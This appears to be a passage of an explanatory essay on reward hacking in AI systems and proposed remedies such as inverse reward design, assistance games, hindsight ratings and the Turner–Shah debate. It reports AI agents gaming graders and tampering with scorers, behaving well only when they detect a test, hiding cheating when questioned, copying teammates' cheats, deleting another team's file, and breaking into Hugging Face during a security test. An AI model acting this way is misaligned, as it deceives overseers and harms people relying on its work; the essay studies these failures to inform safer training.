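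It is less clear how models interpret their own cheating when nobody tells them what to think of it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If models do see them that way, the spread to other misbehaviour might be weaker. But the rationale could equally be an excuse, like the ones Williams and colleagues' model gave for its harmful advice.

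The November study shows that cheating can spread in this way, but it doesn't measure how often. The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and told the model about ways to cheat. A developer who notices the cheating early can fix the tests, and preventing it was one of the remedies that worked.

### Misbehaviour aimed at a grader

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a narrower pattern in which the model misbehaved mainly when it believed something was grading it.

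OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test's scoring system or a monitor that watches the finished product. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. OpenAI also says that versions of several frontier models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward without special prompting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

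The two Anthropic studies look at different things. The first followed misbehaviour from the coding tasks to other kinds of task, and the second related it to the model's beliefs about being graded. Their results can both be right, because a model rewarded for cheating could learn to be dishonest in general, or it could learn to do whatever its grader seems to reward. These lead to different behaviour:

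| Situation | Generally dishonest model | Reward-seeking model |
|---|---|---|
| The grader seems to reward cheating | Cheats | Cheats |
| The grader seems to reward honesty | May still cheat | Acts honestly |
| Nothing seems to be grading | May still cheat | Has no grader to please |

The sabotage in the November study fits the middle column better, since nothing in the coding tasks had rewarded it. Qi and colleagues' result fits the last column. The November study also found that one line in the training prompt changed what the model learned from the same cheating, so different training could plausibly produce different kinds of model. The two findings alone don't establish which difference in training matters. Some models may also be mixtures of these kinds. One model behaved well in conversations but not as an agent, which shows that misbehaviour can depend on the situation without depending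 on a grader.

A reward-seeking model is harder to test, though it seems less dangerous because it should behave normally when it detects no grader. If it identifies a test for cheating and predicts that honesty will score well, it will pass, and its developers will learn little about what it does when cheating would score higher. More training against the same test would only strengthen its tendency to work out what the test rewards. This is one reason some proposals treat a score as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself.

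### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from the tracker's front page, and the others come from TechCrunch's report, as summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

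| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The spread is so wide that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it behaves. Capable agents can evidently be trained without frequent cheating, though the figures don't show what the developers of the models that cheat less did differently.

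Small differences near the top mean much less. A model could average 0.8% over 25 scenarios by cheating one time in five in only one of them. If it always cheated in that scenario, it would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. A different set of 25 scenarios might change the order of the first few models.

The test also defines cheating broadly. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such carelessness is harmful but different from deceiving a grader, and a single percentage combines the two. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't examine them. If a model acts honestly because it recognises the test, it may cheat more often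 in ordinary work.

Other tests seem less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's figures, because the tasks were different and a model that cheats once in a hundred runs has still cheated.

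Cheating rates measured in single agents may also be misleading when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record.

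In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of them could have learned from the record what the grader accepts, as a reward-seeking model would. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Rejecting a cheat therefore gives little protection if other agents can still see it.

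## Inverse reward design: the reward as evidence

When a system treats its score as the goal, cheating helps it reach that goal. A designer could instead build a system that treats the score as evidence of what she wanted, and that doubts this evidence in situations she never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that a person writes by hand.

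"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight in. She left out the penalty because she hadn't considered lava, not because she thinks it is harmless.

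Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. Her reward is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what she wants in others. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the true objective is a latent variable, but the robot infers it from the designer's written reward rather than from observed behaviour.

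### The likelihood and the posterior

A route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. Its reward is the sum of these features multiplied by weights w. The designer wants the weights w* but writes the weights w̃, with a design setting M̃ in mind. Let φ̃(w̃) be the average features of the routes that a robot would take in that setting if it followed w̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

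$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, w^{*} \cdot\, \tilde\phi(\tilde w)}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the choice of a reward. The better the resulting behaviour is by her true weights, the more likely she is to write that reward. The number β measures her skill as a designer, and at zero she writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some weights w are the ones she wants:

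$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot\, \tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w \cdot\, \tilde\phi(w')}\, dw'$$

P(w) is the robot's prior probability for w. The term Z̃(w) sums the same expression over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable by rating all behaviour highly.

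Suppose the design setting has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Each square lowers a route's value by 1 because of the time it takes, and each grass square lowers it by another 1 if the designer minds the robot driving on grass. The dirt route is then worth −6, and the grass route is worth −8 if she minds and −4 if she doesn't. She writes a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. If β is 1, and half of the rewards she could have written lead to each route, the probability that she would write such a reward is 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds now assigns a probability of 0.88 to her minding.

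Now suppose that a square of lava is worth either −10 or 10, and that the robot again starts with even odds. Neither route crosses lava, so the numbers above don't change and the odds stay even. They would stay even whatever weight she had written for lava, because every weight leads to the same behaviour in the design setting.

The term Z̃(w) is hard to compute because it requires finding the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a limited sample of possible rewards. In the second, the robot works out how its written reward would make it behave in the design setting, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

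### Why the robot must also plan cautiously

A robot can be uncertain about the reward for lava and still drive into it. Suppose it must choose between a four-square route that includes one square of lava and an eight-square detour over dirt.

| Route | If lava costs 10 | If lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour over dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

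The lava route has the higher average reward. Maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average weight for lava here is zero, the value the designer wrote. So despite its inference, the robot would behave as if it had taken her reward literally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights from its posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

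$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

This sends the robot round the lava. They found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step of the route. Some sampled weights will probably be pessimistic about lava, but a single set is much less likely to be pessimistic about every terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point to compare each route with. If the designer describes one action by a row of zeros, that action is worth zero under all weights. The robot will choose it unless another action is better under every candidate set of weights, even though the zeros were an arbitrary choice of units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the robot's average experience in the design setting worked best.

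Caution also makes the robot avoid good things that nobody mentioned. In half of the cases in this example, the "lava" is treasure, and the robot still drives round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a better use of the uncertainty will be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### The experiments with lava

The researchers tested the method in simulated grids. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered the lava.

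In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reason to trust the weight its reward gave to lava. In another version, it had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in the design setting. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally may drive to the lava if it is closer than the real target. A cautious robot goes to the target on which both sensors agree, because the designer's reward would have worked equally well with either sensor in the design setting.

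The hardest version gave the robot no category for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target only, so the reward for lava was arbitrary. This version is the closest to a reward model scoring an answer unlike any in its training data. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in every version. Every method did much worse when the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

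These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The maps were small, the rewards were weighted sums, and the researchers generated the designer's rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with real designers as future work. They also note that the true reward has to be among the candidates, or close to one. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would represent what the designer wants.

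The cautious rule resembles taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. But an ensemble's members disagree because of accidents in how each was trained, whereas inverse reward design derives the disagreement from the design setting, by finding all the rewards that the designer could not have told apart there.

Inverse reward design does not correct mistakes within the design setting. It assumes that behaviour in that setting was truly good to the degree that the designer was skilled. In the robot hand experiment, a system that treated the reward as evidence would conclude that the evaluators probably wanted the hand to hover.

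### Assistance games

A written reward is one piece of evidence, and the designer gives it before the robot starts work. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act together, so the assistant can go on learning what the person wants. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, before inverse reward design. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game with two players who share one reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ and the assistant doesn't. Both are judged by the total reward they earn together:

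$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here π_H and π_R are the person's and the assistant's policies, s is the state of the world, the two a's are their actions, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

In such a game, an assistant has a reason to ask questions. Suppose a tenant wants a lease summary, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to need it to decide whether to sign or to dispute a repair bill. The right summary is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. Guessing is worth 5 on average, and asking is worth 9. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF tends to discourage the question because it usually rewards one reply at a time, and a reply that only asks something is less satisfying than one that looks like an answer.

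They also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal and not on the person's feedback.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with at most about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the building game Minecraft. The person wants to build one of more than 10^400 possible houses on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant sees the grid and what the person does, but not the plan. The reward rises by 1 for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

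A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that combined a neural network with search to play board games. It separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible courses of action.

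The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training. A model that imitated human players took the person's place.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

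With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house with about a fifth less work. Laidlaw and colleagues report that real players also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could learn from a single correction. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest.

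This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what someone does, but weaker evidence that assistance games avoid the problems of learned evaluators. The simulator contained the plan of every house, so training used the true reward. To do the same for lease summaries, developers would need to know how much each summary is really worth to each imagined tenant, and they have no way to measure that. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that θ could be a set of tests. An assistant trained that way would have no reason to fool a person, but it would have a strong incentive to exploit gaps in the tests.

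The theory is also incomplete. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that AssistanceZero performs well in experiments, but that designing algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally was still an open problem. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, and the paper proposes a learning method for a narrower class, communication games.

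### Confidence from a wrong model of the person

An assistant in such a game also needs a model of how the person behaves. If that model is wrong, interacting with the person can make the assistant more certain of a false conclusion.

Suppose an assistant has built a red roof and thinks the player is equally likely to want red or grey. It assumes that a player who wanted grey would have a 50% chance of breaking a red block in any given minute. Ten minutes pass without a correction. Under that assumption, this would happen only about once in a thousand times if the player wanted grey, so the assistant becomes 99.9% sure of red and stops checking. But the player is busy in the cellar and rarely looks at the roof, so the true probability is 5% a minute. With the correct probability, the assistant would be only 63% sure of red. Under its original assumption, another ten minutes without a correction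 would make it 99.9999% sure.

The same thing can happen in inverse reward design if the robot overestimates the designer's skill. In the grass and dirt example, raising β from 1 to 3 makes the robot 99.8% sure that the designer minds the grass. If she had mistyped a number, the robot would be almost certain of something she never meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as unrelated accidents, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

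Laidlaw and colleagues regard an accurate model of the person as essential, and they tested several. The models that produced the best assistants combined imitation of real players with search. Earlier studies had often assumed a player who plans or learns like a machine. The assistants' success with real players shows that an imperfect model was good enough for building houses, where the goal is a definite arrangement of blocks and players fix mistakes they can see.

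An assistant could also consider several models of the person, including one in which the person rarely looks at the roof. It would then become falsely certain more slowly, but only if those models include the right one or something close to it. Someone still has to decide which models to include, because behaviour alone can't separate people's wants from their mistakes.

### Turner's case against aiming at a grader

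The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't try to build a system whose goal is to get high grades from a grader, however good the grader is. He does not object to using grades in training, since a system trained on them may end up with a different goal.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously, and who could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. If he cares about meeting her judgement, he has a reason to study it and find things that fool her. He has no such reason if he cares about working hard, because fooling her doesn't get his homework done.

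Turner's usual example is a system for making diamonds. One part proposes plans and another grades them by how many diamonds they should produce. If the proposer's goal is to get high grades, it searches for plans the grader overrates, even when everything has gone as the designers intended. Turner therefore considers it misleading to call the grade a slightly inaccurate proxy for diamonds, because the designers have given the system a different goal. In his view, they have also built a system that works against itself, since the proposer searches for the grader's errors while the grader has to avoid making them. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand a proposer of comparable intelligence.

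The danger grows with the number of plans a system considers. A system that considers every possible plan is bound to find the one that the grader overrates most. Turner points out that people don't plan like this. Someone who wants a pleasant afternoon with his brother thinks of a few things to do and picks the one that sounds most fun. He judges how much fun each plan would be, but he doesn't search for the plan that would most inflate that judgement.

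Turner also thinks real values can survive some imperfection. Someone may love his mother a little inconsistently and still treat her well for decades. By contrast, a single overrated plan can ruin a grader that is right about nearly all the others.

### Shah's and Byrnes's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agrees that a system aimed at a grader has a reason to exploit the grader's mistakes. He asks how the mother gets a son who cares about working hard. She has to reward something, and if she rewards the wrong thing, her son may come to value difficult work for its own sake, taking harder and harder courses and getting worse and worse marks. Similarly, designers who mistakenly reward pictures of diamonds may get a system whose goal is pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them with all its ability.

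Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, makes the point by distinguishing three concepts of a diamond: the programmer's, the grader's and the system's. A system aimed at the grader exploits the difference between the programmer's concept and the grader's, while one that pursues diamonds directly exploits the difference between the programmer's concept and its own. The second system uses methods that count as making diamonds under its own concept but that the programmer considers loopholes. Pursuing diamonds directly therefore seems to remove the conflict only if one ignores the programmer's concept.

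Byrnes also suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that must evaluate an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he meant systems whose main or only goal is the grader's output, not every system that uses a grader to choose.

A defender of Turner's view then gave Shah a sharper version of the argument. To aim a system at a grader, designers have to give it the intended goal and also build a grader it can't exploit. To aim it directly at diamonds, they only have to do the first. Shah accepted this as a good reason to lean towards the direct approach, but not a decisive one. He thinks both tasks are hard because people can't accurately evaluate what a capable system proposes. If they could, they could build a reliable grader and notice when training was instilling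 the wrong goal. He also sees one advantage in graders. A grader can leave open whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give high scores to plans that help people decide, whereas designers who instil a goal directly have to choose it first.

By the end, the defender agreed that it wasn't obvious which approach was more promising, though he still preferred the direct one on balance. For tasks where people don't yet know what they want, Shah would have chosen the grader if he had to pick one.

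Turner's central claim still holds despite these replies. If a system's goal is a high score, better training makes it better at finding the evaluator's errors, which is a reason not to give it that goal on purpose. But he does not show how to produce the alternative reliably, and any method that uses human judgements in training reintroduces the evaluator's errors. The robot that hovered over the ball had no goal of pleasing anyone, but training still selected its hovering. OpenAI has since reported models that reason about what their grader rewards although nobody designed them to, so deciding not to build the design Turner warns against is not enough to avoid it.

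Part of his objection does not apply to inverse reward design. The robot gains nothing by inflating the designer's reward, because it uses that reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. But it still searches for the plan that scores best under the rewards it has inferred, and if those rewards all share a mistake, the search can find a plan that exploits it.

### Ratings given after the consequences

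Every design a developer might choose has to learn from human judgements, so all of them benefit from better judgements. One way to improve these judgements is to wait for the outcome, because advice can distort a person's prediction of how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings after showing evaluators what happened next.

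Suppose a customer needs a television with a certain feature, and a set has a 30% chance of having it. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells her the true odds, she doesn't buy, but if it assures her that the set is suitable, she becomes 90% confident and buys it.

| What the chatbot tells her | Value she expects after the conversation | Average value once she knows the outcome |
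|---|---|---|
| The true odds | 0 | 0 |
| That the set is suitable | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The reward favours the false assurance if it is her rating straight after the conversation, but the truth if she gives the rating after the outcome, because the chatbot's words can change what she expects of the television but not the television itself.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcomes. The simulation doesn't include the chatbot's claims about the product. They argue that this removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the predicted outcome, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

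The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a simulated user chose among three options with eight features each, which only the chatbot could see. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and kept another 1,200 cases for testing. A purchase that failed the user's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a suitable purchase at £1,000 would score 0.8 if the cheapest suitable option cost £800.

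With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. With hindsight ratings, both rose, and the true score ended above zero. When a user wanted an 8K television and none of the three available had that resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. On general tests of truthfulness, models trained only on the shopping task also did better after training on hindsight ratings, but did worse than the untrained model after training on immediate ratings. In a study with real users, the hindsight model improved both their results and their satisfaction.

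A language model, not people, made the training judgements, and a shopping requirement is unusually easy to check. The method also requires an extra simulation for every judgement, and making that simulation accurate takes work. The chatbot can't influence the simulation's mistakes, but training can still select advice that benefits from them, which the argument about incentives does not cover. If the simulation wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

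Some outcomes also arrive too late or never become visible. Liang and colleagues found that showing the evaluator part of the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true value, and showing all of it aligned the two. Real users nearly always see only part of the outcome. A buyer finds out whether her television has 8K resolution, but she may never find out that the shop next door sold it for less.

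### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Even people who know everything relevant may not choose by the rule that developers assume. The usual remedy is to improve the assumed rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing how people answer.

In one study, people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move loses 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total of the points earned within it. People may instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, where the decisions were closer to the best available.

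These rules can disagree. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. Partial return favours A by 2 points, so under the Bradley–Terry rule a person who judges by partial return picks A with a probability of 88%. But the best possible total from the start is 45, and after clip A the vehicle can reach only 41. Clip A therefore has a regret of 4 and clip B has a regret of 0, so a person who judges by regret picks B with a probability of 98%. A developer who assumes partial return will read that choice as evidence that coins are bad or that moving towards the destination is good in itself.

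Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the point values, so that they knew the true reward, and then tried three ways of bringing their answers closer to either partial return or regret. They displayed that measure beside each clip, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

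| Change | Rule encouraged | People (changed / neutral) | Answers closer to the rule? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
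| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | No clear change | Yes |

Displaying the figure is only a demonstration, because a developer would need to know the reward already to calculate it. Training is usable in practice and had strong effects, but it tires people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is why training in regret did not carry over to a new task, where participants reported more trouble concentrating. Changing the question takes almost no effort but has less effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two new questions clearly moved answers towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards the wrong rule.

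The last column is tentative because the researchers judged it by eye from graphs, and most of the groups were very small. In two rows, the learned reward improved although the answers had not clearly moved towards the rule, so something other than the intended mechanism may have caused the improvement. In the row where the learned reward got worse, people had learned to follow partial return well, but the researchers think such answers didn't contain enough information to determine the reward.

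It also matters which rule people are taught. In the new task, people with no training in either rule already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. Teaching people partial return made their answers fit a standard algorithm's assumptions better, but moved them away from how they naturally judge. The equivalent for a chatbot would be telling raters to consider only how good an answer is right now. Their ratings would fit the usual model better but contain even less information about what happens next month.

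The authors expect the method to matter most for long, multi-step tasks, because the rules mostly coincide when people compare single answers, as they do in most training of language models today. The method also can't correct a false belief. The participants could see the whole map and knew what everything on it was worth, so they never had to judge a clip in which a coin only seemed to be there.
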